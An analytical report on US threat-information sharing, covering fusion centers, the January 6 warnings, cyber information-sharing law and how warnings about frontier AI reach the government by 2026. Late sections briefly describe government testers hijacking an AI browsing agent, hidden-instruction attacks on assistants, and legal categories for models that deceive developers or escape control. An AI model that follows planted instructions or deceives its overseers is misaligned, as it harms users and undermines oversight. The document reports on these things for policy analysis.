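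Some critics thought the investigators had asked too little. *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012), on Marcy Wheeler's national security blog emptywheel, argued that it was odd to judge the centers by how many reports they submitted, even though the results were damning. A center in a quiet state may send few reports on terrorism because the state has few terrorists. On this view, the figures suggested that the country did not need so many centers. That is possible, but the centers would also have submitted few reports if they were missing real plots. The cases of those years, from Zazi to Cox, show that there were plots to find, but that they were rare enough for most centers never to see one.

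The rarity of terrorist plots also limits what the subcommittee's most quoted finding can show. Suppose that ten plots came to light during the 13 months, and that reports from the centers had a 10 percent chance of contributing to each. The chance that they would contribute to none is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A channel that helped with one plot in ten would be very valuable, yet it could easily have helped with none in that period. A count of zero can rule out a channel that helps with most plots, but it cannot distinguish a useless channel from one that helps occasionally.

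Coburn made a broader claim to NPR, saying that in nine years no fusion center had produced any intelligence the government could act on (Johnson, 2012). His staff had read 13 months of one kind of report and looked into a handful of cases from other years. They had not examined nine years of telephone calls between center analysts and FBI agents, or the suspicious activity reports that went directly to the FBI. He also put the cost at "probably in excess of $1.4 billion", the top of a range whose lower end was about a fifth of that.

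The subcommittee's evidence is strong on the reporting channel it studied. Its staff read every draft they could obtain from the period instead of picking bad examples, and they could often quote DHS's own reviewers on what was wrong. The evidence is much weaker on whether the centers were worth having, because nobody had measured what they did for local police. Supporters cited those benefits in October 2012 as a reason to set the findings aside, but they had no better count of burglaries solved or officers protected than the investigators had of plots stopped. If the centers' main value was in helping local police, governors and mayors were best placed to judge it, and there was a reasonable case for asking them to pay a larger share of the cost.

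## Fusion centers since 2012

The Senate investigators had wanted DHS to connect its support for fusion centers to results. DHS already gave each center a yearly score, but the score mostly measured capacity. Centers answered questions about some 50 attributes, and DHS checked the answers and scored each center out of 100. The questions covered four tasks: receiving federal warnings, working out what they meant locally, passing them on, and gathering local information. A center earned points for having an approved plan for each task, trained analysts, a privacy policy and secure equipment. The average score rose from about 77 in 2011 to about 92 in 2013.

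The centers had filled many of the gaps that assessors found in 2010. DHS later added measures closer to results, such as whether police chiefs and other readers found a center's work timely and relevant. Reader satisfaction is better evidence than a written plan, but it cannot show whether the work prevented anything.

In November 2014, GAO found that FEMA still could not reliably say how much grant money the centers received, partly because states had listed projects that had little to do with the centers as fusion center projects. The network grew slightly, to 80 centers by January 2021, and is still about that size.

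### How the mission widened

Few centers focused only on terrorism for long. By 2008 the Congressional Research Service was describing a drift toward "all crimes" and "all hazards", with the latter also including floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. By the mid-2010s nearly every center told DHS that it covered all crimes, and about three quarters said they covered all hazards.

The drift began with the people who set up the centers. Mike Sena directs the Northern California center and has long been president of the National Fusion Center Association. In the House January 6th Select Committee's *Interview of Mike Sena* (2022), he said that most centers grew out of existing police intelligence units, and a handful out of emergency management agencies. The police units already had gang and drug cases and kept them. Their analysts could also argue that terrorists commit ordinary crimes,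 such as fraud and weapons offenses, so looking only for terrorism may miss the early signs.

Funding also pushed the centers beyond terrorism. Federal homeland security grants shrank after about 2010, and states and cities came to pay more than half of the centers' running costs. A governor may go years without facing a terrorist plot, but murders, overdoses and storms are constant problems. Each new task brought in partners such as hospitals, utilities and fire departments, which then wanted help with their own problems.

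Sena gave the House January 6th Select Committee a stronger reason than convenience for covering many kinds of threat. Each federal agency may investigate only certain things, he said, whereas local police can look into almost any crime. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) also faces tighter limits on collecting information about Americans. A center can therefore pick up a threat before anyone knows whether it is terrorism, a school shooting or a personal grudge. This would avoid the trouble NCTC has with plots whose foreign links are unclear. But these wide legal powers also let a center collect information on people who have done nothing wrong.

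### The civil liberties record

In 2015 an investigator at Oregon's fusion center tested a social media search tool by looking for people in Salem who had used the Black Lives Matter hashtag. The search turned up Erious Johnson, the civil rights director of the state's Justice Department, which ran the center. Johnson had posted the logo of the rap group Public Enemy, and the investigator mistook it for a possible threat to police and wrote a memo about it. Johnson sued, and the state settled in 2017 for $205,000.

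Wiley Gill, a convert to Islam in Chico, California, became the subject of a suspicious activity report after police searched his home on a mistaken tip. The report mentioned his conversion and something about flight simulators on his computer screen. Gill said the screen showed a web page about video games. He and four others challenged the national reporting standard in court. In January 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the way the government had adopted the standard, without deciding whether the reports on the five men were justified.

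In June 2020 the group Distributed Denial of Secrets published about 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police organizations, many of them fusion centers. Hackers had taken the files from a small Texas company that ran the organizations' websites. The Intercept described one file from Sena's center, about a student who had emailed California lawyers to ask whether they would represent protesters. A lawyer forwarded the email to local prosecutors and called the student a terrorist, and an investigator in the prosecutors' office filed it as a suspicious activity report. The leak also exposed the personal details of thousands of police officers and of people named in reports, whom the centers had put at risk by trusting one company with so much data.

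George Loder, a Maine state trooper, accused the state's fusion center of keeping improper records on gun buyers, opponents of a power line, and the staff of a summer camp for young people from countries in conflict. He said his superiors punished him for objecting. A federal jury agreed in December 2022 and awarded him $300,000, but it did not rule on whether the records were improper.

Four cases from 80 centers cannot show how common such reports are. There are probably others, because these four became public only through lawsuits, a leak and a whistleblower, even though every center had a privacy policy and earned points for having one.

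I&A had its own scandal in the summer of 2020, when it compiled intelligence on journalists and nonviolent demonstrators in Portland, Oregon. Congress and the press criticized the office severely. On October 30, according to Just Security, a DHS memo required leaders and lawyers to approve any open-source report on election threats before its release. The office most needed to issue warnings quickly about ten weeks later, before the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

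### The warnings before January 6, 2021

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. More than 2,000 people entered the building, and rioters assaulted at least 174 police officers. GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023) describes what ten federal agencies knew beforehand. The attack is the best available test of whether a local fusion center can warn, because this time a center had relevant information two weeks ahead and sent it to agencies responsible for acting on it.

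The first signs reached Sena's center in California. Social media companies had been reporting serious threats there since 2018, after their calls overwhelmed the FBI's San Francisco office. The number of reports quadrupled as the 2020 election approached. Sena took the increase seriously because the companies' reviewers were the same people as before, so they had presumably not just become more nervous. Most of the threats concerned the election in general rather than Washington, and many gave no name or location. The companies often refused to supply more information because vague threats did not meet their rules for emergency disclosure.

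Sena's analysts could not keep up, and some were suffering from reading so many threats of murder. Around early November he asked the companies to report to the FBI's national tip center instead. The FBI accepted most of the terms four of the companies had requested, but would not tell them what became of their reports. The California center then no longer saw the threats. One of its analysts pointed this out to Sena, who later could not say whether the threats had changed after Trump's December 19 tweet calling supporters to Washington.

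The District of Columbia's fusion center, which is part of the city's homeland security and emergency management agency, took up the warning from there.

| Date | What the D.C. center passed on | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 21 | Online threats to "shoot and kill" counterprotesters, and signs of possible violence at the Capitol | I&A, the city's police and others | I&A wrote no report |
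| December 28 | A New York fusion center's report of a post about attacking Democratic members of Congress on January 6 | The FBI and the Capitol Police | The Capitol Police left a D.C. center report of that date out of their assessments |
| January 4 | A request for information on people planning violence | Other fusion centers | The centers arranged to share what they had |
| By January 5 | A tip that a member of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, had bought a sniper rifle and body armor and was flying in | The Capitol Police; the Secret Service had related information from Denver | A senior officer asked for a lookout alert, and Secret Service agents interviewed the man at the airport |

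On January 4, 2021, fusion centers across the country joined a call with Donell Harvin, who ran the D.C. center. In *Threat Coordination Call Notes* (2021), which he emailed that afternoon, Sena listed a rally at the Capitol at 1 p.m. on January 6 and wrote that a "significant number" of people were planning or urging travel to Washington for unrest and violence. The FBI had created a tag, CERTUNREST2021, so that its staff could find related reports in eGuardian. Several centers had noticed car caravans heading for events advertised as "Occupy the Capital."

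The notes were useful for showing other centers what to look for. But they contained no prediction that a crowd would break into the building and no request to strengthen its defenses, and the people who received them had no power to strengthen those defenses. The centers were also limited in what they could share with each other. An official of the fusion center association told GAO that other centers could not give the D.C. center the criminal histories of people traveling to Washington, because the rules restricted these to law enforcement.

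### Why so little followed

I&A's regional staff should have turned the D.C. center's December 21 message into a report for other agencies. The staff told GAO that their leaders had stopped the posting of sensitive reports on unclassified systems after hackers breached government networks. GAO accepted the precaution but pointed out that the staff could have written the report and sent it another way.

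Elsewhere in I&A, a team searching social media found threats from December 21 onward and decided that they were not credible. That decision belonged to other divisions, which never saw the material. Twenty-two of the team's 24 members told the DHS inspector general that criticism over Portland had affected how they handled January 6, and one said that colleagues were afraid to do their jobs. The team did finish a report on January 5 about a man who claimed to have enough ammunition to "win a small war" and planned to attend armed, but I&A did not release it until January 8 and did not send it to the Capitol Police. Officials explained that the Capitol Police did not belong to the intelligence community and were probably getting such information from someone else.

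The FBI's San Antonio office received 45 emails about possible terrorism from the social media site Parler between late November and January 20. Staff put nine of them into the bureau's lead system and could not tell GAO what had happened to the other 36. The D.C. center could not search reports that nobody had entered.

The Capitol Police had the most direct responsibility. In their January 3 assessment, they warned that protesters might target Congress rather than counterprotesters. This was the most important judgment any agency made, but later updates left it out. The force sent the assessment only to sergeants and above, and planned for a manageable and largely nonviolent protest. When GAO surveyed its officers, 159 of the 315 who replied said they had received too little information or none. The police did act on one specific threat, a plan to form a ring around the Capitol, by sending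 a riot control platoon an hour early.

Officials had some reason to doubt what they read. The FBI reviewed 73 referrals from Facebook and judged 72 unrelated to violence on January 6. It also looked into a man who had threatened a mass shooting in Washington that day and concluded that he did not mean it. Two earlier pro-Trump rallies had led to stabbings and street fights, so agencies expected more fights with counterprotesters. But even without proof that any particular writer was serious, officials could see that threats had risen sharply and that many concerned the same place on the same day. Sena's center had noticed the rise, but nobody was clearly responsible for following it once the reports moved to the FBI.

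The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2023) found that officials had disagreed about which agency was in the lead and blamed one another afterward. Its majority staff concluded, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that intelligence officials "could not conceive" of rioters overrunning the Capitol. In *Peters Report Finds Significant Intelligence Failures by FBI and DHS*, the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, called this a "failure of imagination", a phrase used by the 9/11 Commission. That explains the Capitol Police's plans better than I&A's silence, which owed more to fear, unclear rules and a belief that others had passed on the information. NCTC might have drawn the reports together, but they fell outside its remit because they had no foreign connection.

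Sena told NPR (*Why Didn't the FBI and DHS Produce a Threat Report*, 2021) that he was surprised the centers had received nothing from federal agencies about January 6. His centers had sent information to those agencies and expected a national assessment in return, but neither DHS nor the FBI produced one.

The tip about the Proud Boys member worked because it identified a man and his flight, and reached agents who could meet him at the airport. Responding to the other reports required measures such as fences, more officers or troops on standby, which only a senior official with authority over the Capitol could order. The D.C. center belonged to the city government, which did not control the Capitol's defenses. The center might have helped by sending a blunter assessment directly to the officials who did, but the Capitol Police had reached the right judgment themselves on January 3 and still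 did not act on it.

### Proposals in 2026

In July 2025 DHS planned to cut its Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) from about 1,000 people to 275, but paused the plan after police associations and Jewish organizations objected. In May 2026 a House subcommittee approved seven bipartisan bills to reform the office, according to the Office of Congressman August Pfluger's *CTI Chairman Pfluger Holds Subcommittee Markup, Advances Bills to Strengthen Intelligence Sharing* (2026). In March, Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the subcommittee, had introduced another bill that would give DHS two years to move I&A from a headquarters-based model to a field-based one, closer to fusion centers and police.

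Sena said in 2022 that several centers had no I&A officer, and putting more officers in the field would help those centers. An officer who knew the Capitol Police might have called them directly instead of waiting for headquarters to publish something. But the D.C. center's message did reach I&A in December 2020, and the office failed to pass it on. Moving staff out of Washington would not fix that unless they also had clear authority to warn other agencies themselves and better training than their predecessors had before 2012.

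The House Intelligence Committee found that the largest remaining gaps in information sharing were between the federal government and its state and local partners. It recommended that the DNI look for ways to expand cooperation with fusion centers, including by sending them expert analysts from the intelligence agencies. The committee wanted this work to focus on national intelligence priorities. That focus could be awkward for the centers, because governors and mayors who pay for help with local crime may not want their analysts looking for Chinese spies.

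The centers may not be ready for such work anyway. Seth Jones, a security scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the committee in July that fusion centers and most local agencies "don't even know what to look for" when a foreign state is behind the threat, according to AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next 'Failure of Imagination'*. Jones gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the reporting system taught police to notice people photographing dams or testing security, and a foreign government that has broken into a water company's computers may leave nothing for a patrol officer to see.

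Some veterans of the system think it has also become worse at its original job. Paul Goldenberg, a former DHS adviser, wrote in Police1's *Rebuilding intelligence and information sharing in a changing threat landscape* that many small police departments still depend on emailed bulletins and personal contacts. Rick Fuentes, a former head of the New Jersey State Police, told him that the councils through which police chiefs once advised cabinet secretaries had slowly eroded. Goldenberg holds up New Jersey's center, which connects hundreds of towns, as a model. On December 4, 2020, that center had also warned of growing danger to politicians.

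## Sharing threat information with private companies

A patrol officer who reports intruders at a dam cannot see hackers in its computers. In December 2020 FireEye, a private computer security company, revealed that hackers working for Russia had been inside US government networks for months. The same hackers had broken into FireEye, and no law required it to warn the other victims. Its staff had noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account and learned from the employee that it belonged to someone else. They traced the breach to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The hackers had hidden code in Orion updates that about 18,000 customers installed, and they went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

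The designers of the post-9/11 reforms assumed that the government held most of the evidence and had to pass it on. In cyber defense, companies usually see an attack first because it happens on their machines. They also own most of the targets, such as banks, power grids and hospitals. The 9/11 Commission said the private sector controlled 85 percent of critical infrastructure, a figure officials still repeat although it is hard to trace to an actual count. The NSA can spy on foreign hackers abroad, but it has no general power to watch private networks at home. The DNI can set priorities for the CIA, but nobody in government can set them for a bank, so officials depend on what companies choose to send.

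### How an ISAC works

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a body through which companies in one sector exchange threat information. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged industries to form such centers, and in 1999 banks set up one of the first. Others serve sectors such as electricity, health care and aviation. Members usually fund their center through fees.

Suppose an employee of a mid-sized bank opens an email attachment that installs a password-stealing program. The bank's security staff record the sender's address, the internet address that received the passwords, and the program's hash, a short code computed from a file that identifies exact copies of it. They send these to the ISAC through a members' website and mark how widely the information may be shared. Many ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which information marked red is only for its direct recipients,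 amber may also go to those in their organizations and to clients who need it, green may go to the wider security community, and clear may go to anyone.

The ISAC's analysts check whether other members have seen the same program. They remove the bank's name and other identifying details, add advice on what to do, and send members an alert. Another bank can then search its records for the internet address and block it, perhaps the same afternoon.

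The alert resembles a tear line, except that the source needing protection is a company. A bank that had lost passwords might lose customers if its name got out, and ISAC members are often competitors. Anonymity has the same drawback as a tear line, because readers cannot tell whether the report came from a bank with an excellent security team or a poor one. But the ISAC's analysts usually know who sent the report and can call with questions.

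### What a company may send

Many companies' lawyers were wary of this kind of sharing because handing over records of network traffic might break wiretap or privacy laws, and competitors who exchanged information might face an antitrust suit. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove these obstacles. The Act authorizes sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law* described this wording as critical to companies' confidence that they would not face crippling lawsuits.

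The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator describes or identifies some aspect of an attack or a weakness. According to the DHS inspector general's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), this includes signs that someone is probing a network, ways of exploiting a flaw, and the harm an attack has caused. A defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping attacks. Before sending either, a company must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. The bank could send the address the malicious email came from, but not a list of the customers whose passwords it lost.

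A company that follows these rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself, including antitrust suits. The government cannot release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and sharing it does not waive the company's legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains. But the bank's customers can still sue it for failing to protect their passwords. Sharing is voluntary under the Act.

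### The automated exchange

The Act required DHS to build a way for companies to send indicators to the government. In March 2016 the department started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs. People often call the law CISA too.

To join, a company signs the terms of use and connects its computers to the exchange through an encrypted link. The company puts each indicator into a standard format so that other members' software can read it. Software at CISA flags anything that might be personal information, and an analyst reviews the flagged items and removes any unrelated to the threat. CISA then conceals the sender's identity and distributes the indicator through up to three feeds: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and a small one for companies that have signed a further agreement. Recipients can set their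 security software to block a listed address automatically. Companies can also use the exchange indirectly, through an ISAC or a commercial security product.

CISA's analysts also extract indicators from classified reports and remove the secret parts. The recipient may then get an internet address but not the reason it is suspected, which can remain classified.

The exchange is free to use and simpler than the process for suspicious activity reports, because a computer can match an address exactly without anyone judging a stranger's intentions. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that the Act had contributed positively to sharing and that companies had no readily available way to share before it. The second claim is too strong, since ISACs had already existed for more than 15 years, but the Act did create an automated channel between companies and the government.

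### Participants and volumes

The DHS inspector general's figures, most of them from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), show that the exchange has been unstable. In the table, "other participants" include companies, ISACs, state and local governments, and foreign partners.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
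|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | About 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million items left the exchange. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data there from its own system, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA also stopped promoting the exchange that May without explaining why, and at least one major organization found out about it only through its own research.

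The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a security platform that joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the public feed and 83 percent of the federal one. The annual totals add the feeds together, so they count an indicator twice if it appears in both. Without this company's data, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, modestly more than in 2023.

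Even these figures may be too precise. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) examined the counts for 2019 and 2020, but the auditors could not validate the reported growth. CISA's staff could not query the database themselves and gave the auditors contradictory documents.

CISA more than doubled the number of participants after 2016, but nearly all of them only received information. Just 2 of 188 sent CISA any indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did so in 2018.

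### Complaints about missing context

A security team can learn very little from an internet address alone. The team needs to know how the address was used, when, and against whom, because hackers can switch addresses within minutes and a legitimate business may later use the old one. In the 2020 review, 11 of the 17 participants that DHS OIG consulted said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Six had to fill the gaps from other sources. Five called the program effective or helpful.

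Two years later the auditors heard the same complaint from most of the eight organizations they interviewed. Some also reported false alarms, including warnings about harmless addresses. A false indicator can do more immediate damage than a mistaken fusion center bulletin, because software may block a website that employees need before anyone has read the indicator.

CISA upgraded the exchange in March 2022, adding fields for context and a score that reflects whether other sources support an indicator, so recipients can filter out weak ones. In the 2025 review, the participants who responded found the exchange useful. But only 10 of the 135 that DHS OIG contacted did respond, all of them private organizations, and satisfied users may have been more likely to do so. CISA officials also told the auditors that many recipients could handle the volume but struggled to identify what mattered to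 their sector. An ISAC has an advantage here because all its members work in the same industry.

IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) was more positive. The inspectors general of seven departments and offices found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies had received information promptly. However, they were mainly checking whether agencies had complied with the Act, and prompt delivery does not show that the indicators were useful. They also found that the Treasury and ODNI did not use the exchange to receive indicators.

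### Why companies took more than they gave

The company that sends an indicator already knows what is in it, so the benefit goes to everyone else. Suppose a bank spends $2,000 in staff and lawyers' time to prepare a good report, which saves each of 250 other participants $50. Together they gain $12,500, but the bank loses $2,000. If legal protection halves the bank's costs, it still loses $1,000. The bank would be better off sending nothing and reading other participants' reports, but if they all reason this way, no one will send any.

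A liability shield reduces the legal risk of sharing but gives the sender nothing in return. Federal agencies have much less to fear from lawsuits over sharing, yet CISA officials told the auditors that many agencies were reluctant to contribute to the public feed, which suggests that lawsuits were not the only obstacle. Some agencies did not want to use staff time to prepare information for outsiders, and others doubted they had anything new to offer.

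Small companies could describe an attack in an email, but many lacked the staff and software to put the description into the exchange's format. As with suspicious activity reports, senders needed to know whether anyone had used their information. One federal agency complained to the auditors that CISA did not promptly confirm whether the indicators the agency had reported were adequate.

By contrast, the large contributor in 2024 could send another million indicators with little extra work, because its platform already collected them from its customers. This helps explain why a few organizations supplied nearly everything, and why the exchange was so vulnerable to losing one of them. Differences in effort also favor addresses, which a machine can produce by the million, over the context that recipients wanted, which a person usually has to write.

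A sharing group can give companies a reason to contribute by making it a condition of membership. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires its members to contribute a minimum amount of threat intelligence. Such a rule keeps out companies that want to receive intelligence without sharing any, but it also excludes small ones with little to offer. Members may also meet the quota with trivial reports, much as DHS officers did when the department counted their output. In an ordinary ISAC, the pressure to contribute is more personal, because security staff who meet regularly remember who helped them.

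Congress has also tried compulsion, with a 2022 law that directs CISA to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which had been under White House review since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A mandate should bring in reports even when companies gain nothing by sending them. But a company that reports only because it has to may send no more than the rule requires, and a report on an attack that has already succeeded may come too late to help the next victim.

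### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the 2015 Act an expiry date because of concerns about the powers it granted (Lawfare, 2025). The protections lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress restored them on November 12. They lapsed again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Two further extensions have kept them in force, the current one until December 11, 2026.

Industry groups want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if it also barred officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior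 Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension without that condition and a second bill that would have retroactively protected sharing during the first lapse.

There is little evidence of what companies did during the lapses, and the inspectors general's counts stop at the end of 2024. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. He had noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money. The alliance's members had already agreed to share and had systems for doing so, so they would probably have been among the last to stop. Companies may also have expected Congress to restore the protections quickly. The lapses suggest that established sharing can continue for a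 few weeks without the protections, but they do not show that the protections are unnecessary.

The Act's definitions also limit what companies can safely send. Daniel thought they could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wanted Congress to add items such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) considered uncertainty about liability a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. A developer that found a flaw in its model that hackers could exploit could probably report it as an indicator, but would have a much weaker claim to protection if it reported that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the Act concerns threats to computer systems.

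## How warnings about AI reach the US government now

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) may be the only organization that knows one of its models can help make a weapon or has broken into someone's computers. As of December 2026, it could warn several federal offices, but no federal law specifically requires it to warn any of them.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told officials to end Biden's other measures on advanced models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, his administration at the time saw AI mainly as a race with China and believed a hands-off policy would help win it. The administration became more cautious in 2026, after the developer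 Anthropic found that its Mythos model was unexpectedly good at hacking. The federal channels set up since then are voluntary, at least on paper, and most are about hacking.

### Who holds the evidence

Capability tests usually give the earliest sign of danger. Months before the public can use a model, its developer may test whether it can find unknown flaws in software or guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Government and private testers see some models before release, but the developer sees every result first.

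Signs of misuse appear in customers' accounts. If someone spends three weeks asking a model to improve ransomware, the model's developer can usually read the whole exchange. The police generally can't unless the developer shares it or they obtain a legal order.

When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, does something wrong, it can leave evidence in the developer's logs of the agent's actions and in the logs from the victim's machines. The victim may see an intruder without knowing that it was an AI, and the developer may have so many logs that nobody reads the relevant one.

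Thieves may try to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or imitate the model by training another one on its outputs, which is called distillation. The developer's security staff and its cloud provider are best placed to notice. The NSA may detect the same operation by monitoring the thieves.

The government itself collects intelligence about other countries' AI. In June 2026, the White House directed the DNI in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States.

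Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign spy service uses a certain front company, and an AI developer has a customer of that name who keeps asking about power station controls. Because the NSA cannot see the account and the developer does not know that the name belongs to a front company, a warning would require one of them to tell the other.

| Channel | Who tells whom | Compulsory? | Can it carry secrets? |
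|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements and testing group | Developers let government testers use their models, and the testers report what they find | No | Company secrets, and classified material among agencies with clearance |
| Early access under the June 2 order | Developers show the most capable hacking models to the NSA and other agencies | No | Yes |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Companies and agencies exchange flaws found in software | No | The order has no rules on this |
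| NSA's AI Security Center and the partnerships under NSPM-11 | Agencies and developers exchange information about theft and attacks | No | Yes, for people with clearance |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Companies and agencies would exchange threats to AI systems | No | Mainly company secrets, if it works like other ISACs |
| California law, and New York law from January 2027 | Developers report serious incidents to a state office | Yes | Company secrets, but neither law set up a classified channel |
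| Super Intelligence Force's system (in preparation) | Developers would report incidents to the federal government | The task force demands reports but has issued no rule | Not settled |

### Testing models before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests AI models for the government. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The companies agreed to give its staff access to major new models before and after release, and the staff planned to suggest improvements in return.

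In one successful test in 2025, CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with a way of tricking the AI and could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

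CAISI also leads an interagency group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, set up in November 2024. Its founding members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and its laboratories, DHS and the National Institutes of Health. The group is useful because some tests require secret knowledge that other agencies hold. For example, to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which parts are right, and the people who know that work at the Energy Department.

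Developers can decline to take part in voluntary testing. The tests also show only what a model did for the testers, not how customers have recently used it or what agents are now doing inside the company.

### The June 2 executive order

Trump created two more channels on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Several companies may now be using AI models to scan the same program at once, and they may report more flaws than its maintainers can fix. The order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA, DHS's cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director, 30 days to set up the clearinghouse, which is meant to coordinate the scanning, check the flaws and decide which to fix first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily.

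The clearinghouse should help a bank learn which program to update, but it has no clear role when the danger is the model itself. A developer could report a browser flaw that its model had found, but the order does not call for a report that the model had escaped from a test.

The other channel concerns AI models. The order told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and others. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Breaking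 Defense, 2026).

The order states that its section on models does not authorize compulsory licensing. It also covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

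The administration has kept the details of this arrangement private. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials showed companies a final version in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies had to work from memory. Several people told Axios that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. They were unsure whom to contact in the government and who would review their models. One said the definition of a frontier model amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making one.

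Unwritten rules can be reasonable early in a program, while officials and companies work out what is practical. But an engineer who finds something worrying outside office hours needs a number to call, and her employer's lawyers need to know whether she is allowed to call it.

### Warnings about theft

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from foreign governments. It belongs to the part of the agency that shares threat information with defense contractors, and it has published advice on running AI systems securely. In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA (through this center) to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, or by October.

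These partnerships can include exchanging threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, protecting data centers and holding joint exercises in which experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. They are the most natural way for the government to send secret warnings to a developer. If the NSA learns that a foreign service has recruited one of a developer's engineers, it can tell a company official who has a clearance, or write a tear line for one who does not.

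They are less suited to warnings about what a model has done. The memorandum's section on partnerships is about securing AI technology, and it defines "AI incident response" as dealing with malfunctions, attacks and data losses that affect AI systems. An agent that broke into a hospital's network without malfunctioning would fit that definition poorly.

The AI-ISAC is still at the planning stage. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told DHS to set it up with CAISI and the national cyber director, so that critical infrastructure companies could exchange information about threats to AI security. It would serve many industries, so its members might have less in common than a group of banks. It could still be useful for warning about technical threats, such as a new way of hiding instructions in a document to hijack an AI assistant that reads it.

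### Reports under state law

California has the main compulsory channel. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

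The law covers four kinds of incident. The first two are a developer losing control of a model and someone gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights, but these count only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

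The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement is unusual, because governments may otherwise not know about an unreleased model. The state can fine these companies up to $1 million per violation.

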